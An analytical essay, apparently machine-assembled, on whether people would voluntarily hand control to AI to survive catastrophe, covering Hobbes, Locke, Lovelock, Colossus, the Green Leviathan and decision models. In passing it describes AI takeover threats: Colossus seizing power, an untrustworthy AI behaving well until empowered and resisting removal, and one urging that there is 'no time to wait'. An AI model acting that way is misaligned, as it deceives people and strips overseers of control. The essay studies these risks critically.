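# Would people voluntarily hand control to artificial intelligence to survive a catastrophe?

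## The claim and its terms

The claim is that people would choose to give control to an artificial intelligence (AI) if they would otherwise die in a catastrophe, such as a war, an epidemic or the ruin of the climate. This is a prediction about behaviour, so someone can accept it and still think the choice would be a terrible mistake.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reviewed the literature on "loss of control" and found mostly takeover scenarios, in which a capable system with its own goals escapes human restraint. The defences against such a takeover are tests for hidden goals, limits on what a system can reach, and an off switch, but these would not stop people from handing over control willingly. If the prediction is right that they would do so, a dangerous AI would not need to seize power. It would only need to be available and look competent when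 people were frightened enough.

Experts already treat a milder version of this as a risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which surveyed a panel of 272 experts over several rounds. One of the risks it covers is that people delegate key decisions to AI systems and lose control and autonomy as a result. They do this without the pressure of a catastrophe, and the harm is that they feel disempowered or lose their mental skills.

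### Where the idea comes from

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (roughly, that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable), expressed two halves of this idea nine years apart. In March 2010 he told the Guardian that even the best democracies suspend themselves when a major war approaches, and that climate change might be as grave a threat. "It may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while," he said. Andrew Dobson, a professor of politics, discussed the remark in openDemocracy's *James Lovelock* and traced it back to the 1970s, when writers such as William Ophuls argued that scarcity would end liberal democracy. Lovelock wanted a few trusted, accountable people in charge and did not mention machines.

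Lovelock introduced the machines in his book *Novacene* (2019), and Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020) is his own text adapted from it. By "cyborgs" he meant intelligent beings that will have designed and built themselves out of today's AI systems. He expected them to outstrip humans by a factor of thousands and then millions, but he told his readers not to worry and concluded that "Gaia will keep the peace." He reasoned that the cyborgs will need a cool planet as much as people do, and because living things keep the planet cool, the cyborgs will need the living world, at least at first.

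A shared need for a cool planet gives a machine a reason to look after whatever does the cooling, but no reason to leave people in charge. Lovelock acknowledged this, comparing future humans to pet dogs and to the plants at Kew Gardens. He did not describe anyone choosing this arrangement. Key-young Son came closer to linking a voluntary handover with survival in *World at a crossroads*, an opinion article for the South China Morning Post. He suggested that machines cleverer than people may be the only hope left to a world facing wars and a changing climate.

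The idea appeared much earlier in fiction. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American president gives a computer irreversible control of the country's nuclear missiles. He expects a logical machine without emotions to keep the peace better than nervous men would, and he dismisses the doubts of the computer's designer. Colossus then links with its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link, both machines launch missiles until the governments give in, and Colossus goes on to take over the world.

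Only the first half of the story bears on the prediction. In it, a government that fears annihilation deliberately hands over something vital, its missiles, and makes sure that it cannot take them back. The president gives Colossus nothing else. Colossus takes the rest by force in the second half, which is an ordinary seizure of power and the part people tend to remember.

### A ladder of control

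Chin and colleagues define "control" as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A town council that lets a computer run its flood barriers still sets the goals, since it decides how much flooding to tolerate and at what cost, and it can change its mind next year. If the council could never change its mind again, it would have lost the ability to set goals, even if the town stayed dry. A defender of handing over control would reply that people about to drown have very little ability to achieve goals of any kind, and that the handover would restore some of it.

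Delegation means letting another person, body or machine decide or act on one's behalf, within limits and while keeping the power to take the task back. A handover means transferring final authority over broad public decisions to an AI in a way that people could not easily reverse. A five-level scale helps to measure the range from asking an AI for advice to giving it control of a country.

| Rung | Who decides | Everyday example |
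|---|---|---|
| Advice | The machine suggests; a person decides and acts | A satnav proposes a route |
| Action with approval | The machine prepares an action and waits for a yes | A shopping assistant fills a basket and waits for the buyer to press "pay" |
| Action with an override | The machine acts unless a person stops it | Cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes |
| Action without an override | The machine acts and nobody can stop it in time | An airbag fires in a crash |
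| Handover | The AI has the last word on broad public matters, and people cannot easily take it back | None with an AI; the nearest thing in private life is an irrevocable trust, in which an owner signs property over to a trustee for good |

Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, date that scale to 1978 and describe its levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human stops it within a set time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

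A newer scale covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named for the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Even this top level is only the third rung of the ladder in the table, because somebody can still stop the machine. Both scales describe how a person and a machine divide up a task, not who governs.

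The rungs also mix how easily people can stop the machine with how much it decides. An airbag is on the fourth rung, but hardly anyone minds because it does one job in a fraction of a second and engineers have crashed many cars to test it. A handover would give an AI broad and lasting control, with no comparable test record. Someone's trust in airbags is therefore almost no evidence of whether they would let an AI set taxes, ration fuel and overrule parliament. Most evidence on how people treat machines comes from the lower rungs, especially advice, and applying it to the top rung requires a large extrapolation.

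An override is a person's practical ability to stop or reverse what an automated system does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three requirements: the people responsible need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. A hospital in that position is formally on the third rung but in practice on the fourth, even though nobody there decided to make that change. This is an example of drift, the loss of control through many small and separately reasonable acts of delegation. Drift is a rival explanation to the idea that people would hand over control in a single dramatic choice.

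### Seconds, months and decades

Existential pressure is a situation in which people believe that they or their society will perish unless something changes. A false alarm therefore creates as much pressure as a real danger if people believe it, and someone could raise a false alarm deliberately.

How soon the danger will arrive affects how much people can check before handing over control, how much control they give up, and for how long. A person in a smoky corridor has only seconds, so she cannot check a machine's track record or consult anyone, and approving each step may take longer than she has. But she gives up little control, and she gets it back as soon as she is outside.

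A war or a pandemic lasts months, sometimes years, so governments have time to meet and vote. They often take emergency powers, which give a government or an official extra authority until the crisis ends. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga defends such powers in principle. He argues that a government's legitimacy rests partly on its ability to keep people safe, and that in an emergency this duty can conflict with democracy and rights, as it did when states restricted movement and association during COVID-19. People tolerate a lot during such crises because they expect them to end.

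Climate change unfolds over decades, which leaves time to argue, to test an AI on small tasks first, and to change governments several times. But it has no clear beginning or end. In *Exceptional Circumstances*, a 2016 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, the sociologist Nico Stehr asked how anyone would pinpoint when such an emergency began or, more troublingly, when it ended, and whether a state that had absorbed massive powers would easily give them back. Democracy Without Borders raises the same objection to a passage in one of Lovelock's books, where he wrote that surviving climate change may require suspending democratic government for as long as the emergency lasts. It objects that the emergency would be perpetual. Lovelock had proposed a measure suited to a crisis of months for one that lasts decades. His critics had human rulers in mind, and their objection is stronger against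 a machine because it doesn't grow old and die.

The prediction requires panic and a broad, lasting transfer of control at the same time, and these cases don't combine them. Pressure is most intense in the fire, where the person gives up very little control. A broad and lasting transfer makes most sense for climate change, where the pressure is spread over a lifetime. Both conditions could occur together if a slow crisis suddenly became acute, for example through several failed harvests in a row.

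### Four conditions

For a society to hand over control in order to survive, four things have to be true at once:

1. People believe that the danger is fatal.
2. They believe that the AI can avert it.
3. They see no acceptable alternative.
4. Someone has the authority to make the transfer.

The first is less stable than it looks, even in a well-informed person such as Lovelock. *In the media*, the press page of a website about him, carries an msnbc.com report of April 2012 in which he admitted to having been "alarmist" about climate change, two years after he had talked of putting democracy on hold. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from *Novacene*, he wrote that he at first thought warming would soon be catastrophic for humans and later stopped regarding it as an immediate existential threat, but by 2019 he was calling overheating the greatest threat to life on Earth. A population that changed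 its mind as often would soon regret an irreversible decision.

To meet the second condition, people must think both that the AI can save them and that it will. Lovelock tries to show that it will by arguing that humans and machines share a need for a cool planet. He told Science Focus, in *James Lovelock*, that cyborgs would be obliged to help with the cooling in their own interests. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* summed up the likely terms, under which the machines would have an incentive to conserve people, though perhaps as pets and playthings. People deciding whether to hand over control would want to know how the AI would treat them afterwards, as well as whether it would save them.

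The prediction is probably weakest on the third condition, because the lower rungs of the ladder are themselves alternatives to a handover. An AI that could work out how to save the climate could presumably write the plan down, and people could then carry it out, or let the AI carry it out while they kept an override. A handover becomes necessary only if something rules those options out. In a fire, the need for speed does, but a catastrophe that unfolds over decades leaves time for them, so the case for a handover has to be that people would read the good advice and fail to follow it. The argument that people would trade control for survival, which some of its users call the Green Leviathan, depends heavily on that claim.

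The fourth condition is that whoever hands over control must have the authority to do so. A person can hand over her own decisions but not her neighbours'. The president in *Colossus* could hand over the missiles because he commanded them. A legislature might be able to hand over more, subject to its constitution and courts. No one has the authority to hand over the planet's energy, land and industry, which is roughly what averting climate change this way would involve.

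Because all four conditions must hold together, moderate doubts about each add up. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of holding once the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be about 24%. The conditions also help separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people will choose the AI if the danger is fatal, the AI can help and nothing else can. This may well be true, since most of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions. The second is that such a situation will actually arise, and this is the one that, if true, would make a dangerous AI's work easy.

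### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a handover. What exists is evidence about situations that share some of its features.

Researchers have staged emergencies to see whether people will follow a machine. They worry mainly about overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its known performance justifies. These experiments come close to producing real fear, but they test only a single decision made within seconds. Other researchers model climate action with the collective-risk dilemma, a laboratory game in which a group must jointly pay enough to avoid a probable loss of everything. The players risk only money. Pollsters can ask directly about giving authority to an AI, which no experiment can stage, but respondents face no consequences for their answers.

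Frightened societies have transferred sweeping powers, and some did not get them back, but they gave those powers to other people, not to machines. Automated safety systems do give machines control where real lives are at stake, but each system does one narrow job that its designers specified in advance.

The closest thing to a broad transfer of control today is happening inside the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes these firms passing their own research work to AI agents, and much of the checking of that work to other agents. People there still set the overall direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to start delegating those too. On their account, the companies delegate because they face competition and waiting for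 humans slows them down, so the handoff doesn't require anyone to believe that the alternative is death.

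## The argument that people would trade control for survival

The claim that people would give an AI control to survive is a new version of a 17th-century argument. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argued that people who fear for their lives have good reason to submit to a ruler they cannot remove. He wrote during the English Civil War, and the danger he had in mind was other people. The modern version replaces civil war with climate catastrophe and the ruler with an AI.

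### Hobbes's bargain

Hobbes argues that people are insecure because they are roughly equal in strength. Even the weakest can kill the strongest with a plot or a few allies. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same field become enemies. A cautious person then does best to overpower his neighbours before they overpower him. This can happen even if most people aren't wicked, because those who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot last long on defence alone when some of their neighbours enjoy conquest.

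Hobbes uses "war" to mean a standing readiness to fight, just as bad weather means many days of likely rain rather than a single shower. Nobody farms or builds under that threat, because others may take what they produce. Worst of all, he says, people live in "continual fear, and danger of violent death." He expects readers to find this too gloomy, so he asks why they lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own children and servants, when they already have laws and armed officers to protect them.

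Fear of death also gets people out of this condition. It comes first on Hobbes's list of the passions that incline them to peace, and they can use reason to work out the terms. But a promise to stop fighting is worthless if nobody enforces it, because anyone who keeps it is exposed to attack by those who break it. Hobbes rejects some less drastic remedies. A small alliance fails because a slightly larger one can beat it. A huge crowd fails too if each member follows his own judgement, and a leader chosen for one war can't keep the peace afterwards, when the allies fall out among themselves.

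The remaining option is authorisation, in which each person tells every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, the sovereign, on condition that the others do the same. From then on everyone counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace and safety. The subjects make this promise to each other and the sovereign promises nothing, so he cannot break the agreement.

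This is a full handover, broad and meant to last. Hobbes knew it was dangerous. In a passage Mittiga quotes, he allows that people may imagine many evils coming from such unlimited power, but answers that perpetual war is much worse. He lets subjects stop obeying only where obedience would bring about their own death. He also held that a promise made out of fear can still be binding.

Hobbes writes only of a sovereign who is a man or an assembly of men. But the sovereign's job, as he describes it, is to turn many wills into one and to have enough force to impose the result, and an AI that controlled the police and the power grid might be able to do that. Hobbes did not suggest obeying a machine, though in the introduction to *Leviathan* he asks why a watch, or any engine that moves itself by springs and wheels, shouldn't count as having "an artificial life."

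### The Green Leviathan

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, set out the climate version. Coeckelbergh (2020), in *AI for climate*, describes two ways of using AI to change how people live. One is to nudge them, for instance by arranging a supermarket so that low-carbon food is the easiest to pick up. The other is to let AI govern, and the reasoning for it goes like this:

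1. Without governance at the level of the whole planet, climate change is likely to end in disaster.
2. National institutions cannot supply it, because each state does what it wants and free-rides, which means that it enjoys the benefit of other states' cuts without making its own.
3. The problem may also be too complex for human intelligence alone.
4. An AI, or a green government with an AI's help, could fill both gaps. It would gather data, make policy from them, and regulate countries and individuals so that humanity met its climate goals.
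5. People would lose much of their freedom, but they would survive.

Coeckelbergh compares this ruler to Hobbes's and calls it the Green Leviathan. He rejects the argument as a false dilemma, writing that people do not have to choose between a free-for-all and a global authoritarian government. Some states, for example in Europe, already restrict people's freedom somewhat to protect the environment but still leave them plenty.

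*Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) opens with a story that Ritter (2022) retells in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*. A man who fought for a green future, or an eco-terrorist, depending on one's view, leaves prison after 20 years. He is delighted to find that his side has won and that humankind and nature are safe. Then he discovers that smart technologies control and manipulate everyone's behaviour to prevent a climate catastrophe, and that the beautiful green world has become one big prison.

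Coeckelbergh answers in the book by arguing that freedom includes being able to live a good life with others, which a ruined climate would prevent. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, every carbon tax would take some of it away, and saving the climate would seem to lead towards a society without freedom. On his broader view, a democratic society can restrict some behaviour without becoming less free overall.

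This deals with a state that wants to regulate itself. It does less to solve the free-riding problem that the argument began with, and Coeckelbergh admits that climate action by only some states is neither effective nor fair. Ritter ends his review by asking whether strong, democratic institutions with a global reach are politically possible, and the European example doesn't settle that. The middle way shows that the choice is false within a country, but only makes it seem likely that the choice is also false for the planet.

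Installing the Green Leviathan worldwide by consent would be difficult, though. States that cannot agree on how much coal each may burn would have to reach a much bigger agreement on which AI will rule them and what it should aim for. If they could do that, they could probably agree on coal without the AI. A defender might answer that a single agreement is easier than decades of compliance, because the AI would enforce everything after the signing. But until the AI is in control, the states have only each other's word, and Hobbes explained why that isn't enough. A powerful state could impose its own AI on the rest, but then the rest would not have handed over control voluntarily.

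Hobbes did not think that kings needed a ruler above them. He wrote that they face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But their subjects can still work in safety, so the kings' rivalry does not cause the misery that a war between individuals would. The Green Leviathan argument holds only if climate change has ended this exception. Perhaps it has, since a farmer under a peaceful government can still lose his harvest to other countries' emissions.

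The danger from climate change is also much less equal than the danger Hobbes described. In his account, anyone might be killed in the night, so everyone has the same reason to agree to a sovereign. Coeckelbergh notes that a Pacific islander is far more exposed to climate change than a young person in a Western city that will probably not flood. The countries most able to build a Green Leviathan are generally not the ones most at risk.

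It is unclear whether people in the scenario choose to give up control. *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (Coeckelbergh, 2023) says that humankind cannot deal with freedom and "therefore delegates its decisions to AI," but a few lines later it says that the AI decides it had better rule. Only the delegation is voluntary. Coeckelbergh compares the scenario to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks free will is a burden that the Church should lift from people. That motive is different from fear of death, because people who find choosing a burden might give it up even when they are safe. Coeckelbergh calls the scenario science fiction and uses it to show the tension between freedom and climate action, not as a forecast.

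### When a handover would pay

A small decision model shows what the argument depends on. Let survival with people in control be worth 1 and death be worth 0. Survival under AI rule is worth *v*, which is less than 1 for anyone who minds losing control. Let *r* be the chance of survival if people keep control, and *s* the chance that the AI is trustworthy and succeeds. If it is not, assume that everyone dies. Keeping control is then worth *r* and handing over is worth *s* × *v*, so people should hand over if

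*s* × *v* > *r*

Suppose people have a 20% chance of surviving on their own (*r* = 0.2), think the AI has a 50% chance of saving them (*s* = 0.5), and would consider life under it 60% as good as life in charge (*v* = 0.6). These numbers are invented to show how the model works, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose also that these people could wait to find out whether the AI is trustworthy, at a 5% risk that doom arrives first.

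| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control for good | 0.2 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Hand over now, irreversibly | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Wait, find out, then decide | 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.38 |
| Hand over now, and take control back at no cost if the AI proves untrustworthy | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.40 |

An irreversible handover gives people a better chance of survival than keeping control for good, so the argument works if those are the only two choices. But both of the other options are better than an irreversible handover. Waiting is better because people who learn that the AI is untrustworthy still have their own 20% chance, which they would have lost by handing over control immediately. Waiting stays better until the risk of doom in the meantime reaches 25%. At that point, the chance of survival from waiting falls to 30% (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30), the same as from an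 immediate irreversible handover.

The last choice in the table is really a very broad delegation. It comes out best, but that result depends heavily on the assumption that people can take back control "at no cost". An untrustworthy AI is the most likely to resist losing its power. If people could get control back only half the time, this choice would be worth 0.35, less than waiting. The override has to work at least 80% of the time to match waiting at a 5% risk.

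Waiting also has a weakness, because an untrustworthy AI might behave well until it has power. If the wait taught people nothing, they would have run the 5% risk for no benefit, and the value of waiting would drop to 0.285. But the wait doesn't have to be a very good test. If it never rejects a trustworthy AI, then with these numbers waiting beats an immediate handover as long as it exposes at least about one in six untrustworthy ones.

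Someone with a low opinion of human government and high hopes for an AI should still wait before giving it control if waiting is safe enough. Giving up control irreversibly is the best choice only if waiting is very risky. If an AI or a company selling one wants control, it could therefore be expected to claim that there is no time to wait, and frightened people are badly placed to check that claim. For climate change, the claim would be true only if a year of testing were extraordinarily risky.

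Coeckelbergh's middle way can be read as a claim about *r*. If ordinary regulation raised the chance of survival from 0.2 to anything above 0.3, an irreversible handover would be worse than even keeping control for good. Whether *r* is as low as 0.2 for climate change depends on the scientific evidence about extinction. The answer also depends on *v*, which people judge differently. With *r* and *s* as above, anyone who values life under the AI at less than 0.4 should refuse. Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death in 1775, valued life without liberty at zero or below, so no promise of safety would have persuaded him. A vote would have to bind both people like him and people who would hardly notice the change.

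### Polecats and lions

John Locke, writing a few decades after Hobbes, thought the bargain was foolish. In his *Second Treatise of Government*, he complained that it assumes people would take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions." The polecats and foxes are one's neighbours, who are dangerous but not very powerful, and the lion is the absolute ruler meant to protect everyone from them.

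Locke agreed that people should leave the state of nature and let a common authority judge their quarrels, but he objected to a ruler whom nobody can judge. If such a ruler wrongs a subject, the subject has no court to go to, so the two are still in the state of nature with each other. The subject is worse off than before, since he has lost the right to defend himself. Locke wanted legislatures made up of many people, with nobody exempt from the laws they passed. On the ladder of control, he would accept a great deal of delegation but insist on an override.

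The model above treats an untrustworthy AI as no worse than the catastrophe, but some futures under such an AI might be worse than death. If people value an untrustworthy AI at −0.2 instead of 0 (again an invented figure), handing over control is worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. Keeping control is worth the same, so a handover no longer has an advantage.

A defender of AI rule has two replies. The first is that Locke was talking about men. He mocked the idea that absolute power "purifies men's blood" and said that a man who was insolent in the woods would be no better on a throne. A machine has no use for a king's luxuries, and its designers might be able to build it without the vices that make kings dangerous. This may be right, but an AI without those vices could still make a mistake or pursue a badly chosen goal, and people would still have nowhere to appeal.

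The other reply is better. Locke's comparison works because polecats are only a nuisance. People who are about to die anyway face something much worse, and for them the lion might be worth the risk. Hobbes and Locke disagree partly about how bad life is without an absolute ruler, which in the model is a disagreement about *r*.

An absolute ruler would be worse if it were a machine. Hobbes's argument rests on people being equal enough to kill each other, and this includes a king, who sleeps and needs guards who might turn on him. His subjects keep that crude check on him even after they have signed everything else away. An AI powerful enough to run the planet would not be vulnerable in this way, so people who submitted to it would lose even that check.

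### Emergency rule by people

Mittiga's 2022 article is the best-known recent defence of authoritarian climate measures, though it does not involve machines. He distinguishes a government's foundational legitimacy, which is its ability to keep people safe, from its contingent legitimacy, which is its use of power in ways people find acceptable. Today, acceptable use usually means democracy and individual rights. Ideas of what is acceptable have changed a great deal over history, but the need for safety has not. When the two kinds of legitimacy conflict, he puts safety first because people must survive in order to live well.

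For example, he says this might justify a government restricting meat, censoring climate disinformation, barring people with ties to fossil-fuel companies from office, or setting up a body that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. He imagines a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" with the power to strike down laws. An AI could fairly easily fill one or all of the seats on such a court.

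Mittiga sets limits, however. Emergency measures must be necessary, meaning that no other workable option remains, and they must have a reasonable chance of success. They must also be proportionate, so that a government uses them only as far as the crisis requires and only in areas relevant to it. He presents the argument as a warning to act before an emergency makes such measures legitimate. He would reply to the example of Patrick Henry that Henry was attacking oppression in normal conditions, not measures people need to stay alive. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because some people would choose death over submission even in an emergency.

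In the main reply, *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, political scientists Lazar and Wallace (2025) argue that democracies do better on climate than authoritarian governments and have special strengths in a crisis, such as flexible institutions and a good flow of information. Wallace (2025), in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?*, adds that authoritarian governments face political constraints too. China may build transmission lines faster than the United States, but putting thousands of coal miners out of work is not much easier there. He also argues that free elections give leaders a strong reason to learn from failure, and that solutions imposed without public involvement tend not to last.

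In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) says he never claimed that authoritarian governments handle climate change better. He says good evidence is lacking either way and nearly all governments have failed, with annual emissions up by more than half since 1992. He and his critics Lazar and Wallace disagree more sharply about what counts as an emergency. Lazar and Wallace hold that an emergency must be sudden and temporary, and that climate change is neither, so there is time to make laws. Mittiga asks them to imagine an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth at the end of the century unless states work together for decades to stop it. He thinks this would plainly be an emergency, even though it would be neither sudden nor brief.

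He is probably right about the asteroid, but his example doesn't show that anyone should suspend elections for 70 years. Mittiga doesn't think so either. He favours protest and citizens' climate assemblies, with members chosen by lot and legal authority. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they attacked a straw man and say they don't want to keep democratic institutions as they are. Both sides want a more active democracy, and they differ mainly over how much emergency power it may need.

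Other research suggests that the type of government is less decisive than either side claims. Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, argue that industries with an interest in carbon can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. Taking power from voters therefore doesn't remove the industry's influence. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds wide variation among autocracies, depending on both their fossil-fuel wealth and the limits on the leader's power.

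An AI ruler might avoid some of these problems. It would own no oil shares, and officials would find it harder to hide bad news from a system that read the sensors directly. But the oil company might have helped write the AI's goals. And if people could not vote the AI out, it would lack the pressure to correct itself that Wallace values in democracies.

Mittiga's three limits are harder for a handover to meet. A handover isn't necessary as long as people could follow the AI's advice without being bound to obey it. Nobody can show that it has a reasonable chance of success, because this kind of government has never existed. It is also disproportionate almost by definition, since emergency powers are supposed to be confined to the crisis and end with it. A careful case for authoritarian measures in an emergency therefore supports, at most, delegating a limited task to an AI until a set date.

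### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), has made a similar calculation about whether and when to build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes. The paper does not address whether people should obey a superintelligence.

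In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Almost all of that startling figure comes from the size of the prize, a life 35 times as long. If the AI added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at about 33%. The bargain is also more attractive than Hobbes's, because Bostrom's patient hopes to wake up far better off than before, while Hobbes's subject only hopes to stay alive.

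Bostrom then lets the patient wait for a better surgeon, which means delaying the AI's launch while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay depends on the starting risk and the speed of that research. Fast progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress usually does too because waiting barely reduces the risk. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes. If the starting risk is extreme and research makes no difference, the best choice in the model is never to launch. For many of the model's settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the AI is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is close to the "wait and find out" row in the table.

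The calculation covers only people who are already alive and leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if the AI killed everyone. Bostrom also tells readers, in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, not to fixate on the specific numbers. Some readers were still angry. Häggström says in *Full speed ahead* that the kind of acceleration the paper defends is abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the conclusion follows from an unusual set of assumptions, which the paper should have stated at the start instead of flatly asserting that surgery is the right analogy. The commenter has a point, because a reader who cares about people not yet born could accept the arithmetic and still reject the advice.

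Surgery is misleading in another way as a model for obeying an AI. A patient under anaesthetic gives up all control, but only for a few hours and one operation. She also consents only for herself, whereas launching a superintelligence puts everyone at risk. The people deciding whether to launch it, perhaps including an elderly president, may not weigh that risk as everyone else would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

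### From a good reason to a prediction

Even a perfect argument that people should hand over control would not show that they will. Hobbes justifies an arrangement by arguing that what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) calls "suitably situated rational, free, and equal persons" would agree to it. People in a catastrophe are not suitably situated, because they are frightened and badly informed, and some have much more power than others.

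Hobbes did make claims about how people actually behave, such as that they lock their doors and fear death. Readers used to think he also held that people always act in their own interest, but the entry on *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* in the same encyclopedia reports that scholars now widely reject this reading. If people did always act in their own interest, showing that handing over control would help them stay alive would go most of the way to showing that they would do it.

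One of Hobbes's own observations counts against the prediction. He wrote that almost everyone will admit that others are wittier or more learned, but will hardly believe that many are as wise as himself. People like that might refuse to defer to a machine long after its record justified some trust. Fear could instead lead them to trust an unproven machine because they could not bear to wait for it to be tested.

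In the worked example, both groups would be making a mistake. The proud group would keep control at 0.20 when something better was available, and the frightened group would accept 0.30 when a short wait was worth 0.38. Predicting what people would do requires knowing which of these mistakes they are likely to make. The model can't be used to work that out because it assumes people make no mistakes.

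## Whether a choice made to avoid death is voluntary

Anyone who predicts that people would voluntarily hand over control has to explain what "voluntarily" means when the alternative is death. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, but any sensible man will do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such acts "mixed" but thinks they are closer to voluntary, because the captain moves his own arms and could have kept the cargo. He considers an act compelled only if the person contributes nothing to it, as when the wind carries him off.

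By this standard, members of a parliament act voluntarily when they vote during a famine to give control to an AI, even if they can never undo it. Aristotle says that a man who has thrown a stone can't get it back, but it was in his power to throw it. He also distinguishes acting voluntarily from choosing, which requires deliberation, so a panicked vote might be voluntary without being a choice in his sense.

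An act can also be voluntary but wrong. Aristotle would pardon someone who did wrong under pressure that nobody could withstand, but he thinks a person should die rather than do certain things, such as kill his own mother. Patrick Henry presumably thought the same about submission.

A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm still commands his ship. Handing control to an AI is more like giving permanent command to a stranger who says he can get the ship through, so it matters whether the captain knows who the stranger is. Aristotle holds that an act done in ignorance of the circumstances is involuntary if the person later regrets it. One of his examples is a man who gives someone a drink to save him and kills him instead. On this account, people who handed control to a dangerous AI because they mistook it for a rescuer would have acted involuntarily if they later regretted it.

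### Opposite verdicts on the same facts

Hobbes argues in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that people must keep promises they make out of fear. A man who promises an enemy a ransom in return for his life has to pay it, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace with a stronger one has to keep it. The man receives his life in exchange for the ransom, and a person may lawfully promise, out of fear, anything he may lawfully do without a promise. Hobbes makes an exception for self-defence. People give up rights to stay alive, so nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill, wound or imprison him.

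The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, not on the person's tastes. Colburn (2008), in a paper with the same title, retells her example of Daisy, who lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave, but stays because the journey would kill her. Daisy is free to go, since nobody is stopping her, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives behind a fence she cannot cross, but she likes her city and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to leave.

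Suppose a country has food for six weeks, and an AI can feed everyone, but only if it gets final authority permanently. Nothing else has worked, and the people agree. Hobbes would consider the agreement valid, but Olsaretti would say it was not voluntary. The difference would matter if the people wanted control back once they were safe. Hobbes would say they had to put up with the AI because they had agreed to it. Olsaretti thinks people are responsible for the bad consequences of a choice only if they made it voluntarily, so she would not accept their agreement as a reason they must put up with the AI.

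A practical argument for Hobbes's view is that if promises made in desperation didn't count, nobody would have much reason to accept one, and desperate people would have fewer ways out. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, makes a similar objection to applying Olsaretti's account to contracts. If courts refused to enforce any agreement that very poor people made because they lacked an alternative, the poor would find it much harder to escape poverty. But this matters less for a handover, because an AI with irreversible control doesn't depend on anyone keeping their word.

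One condition for a handover is that people see no acceptable alternative, which makes their choice non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account. The pressure that makes a handover more likely therefore also makes it less voluntary, except for people like Wendy, who would have wanted the AI in charge anyway. The prediction can still be true in Aristotle's weaker sense of "voluntary", which is enough to distinguish a handover from a machine taking control.

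People's beliefs about the danger also matter. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because a robber points a gun at her. The gun is empty, but she doesn't know that, so on Olsaretti's account she acts non-voluntarily. By the same reasoning, a country that handed control to AI because it believed a false alarm would also act non-voluntarily.

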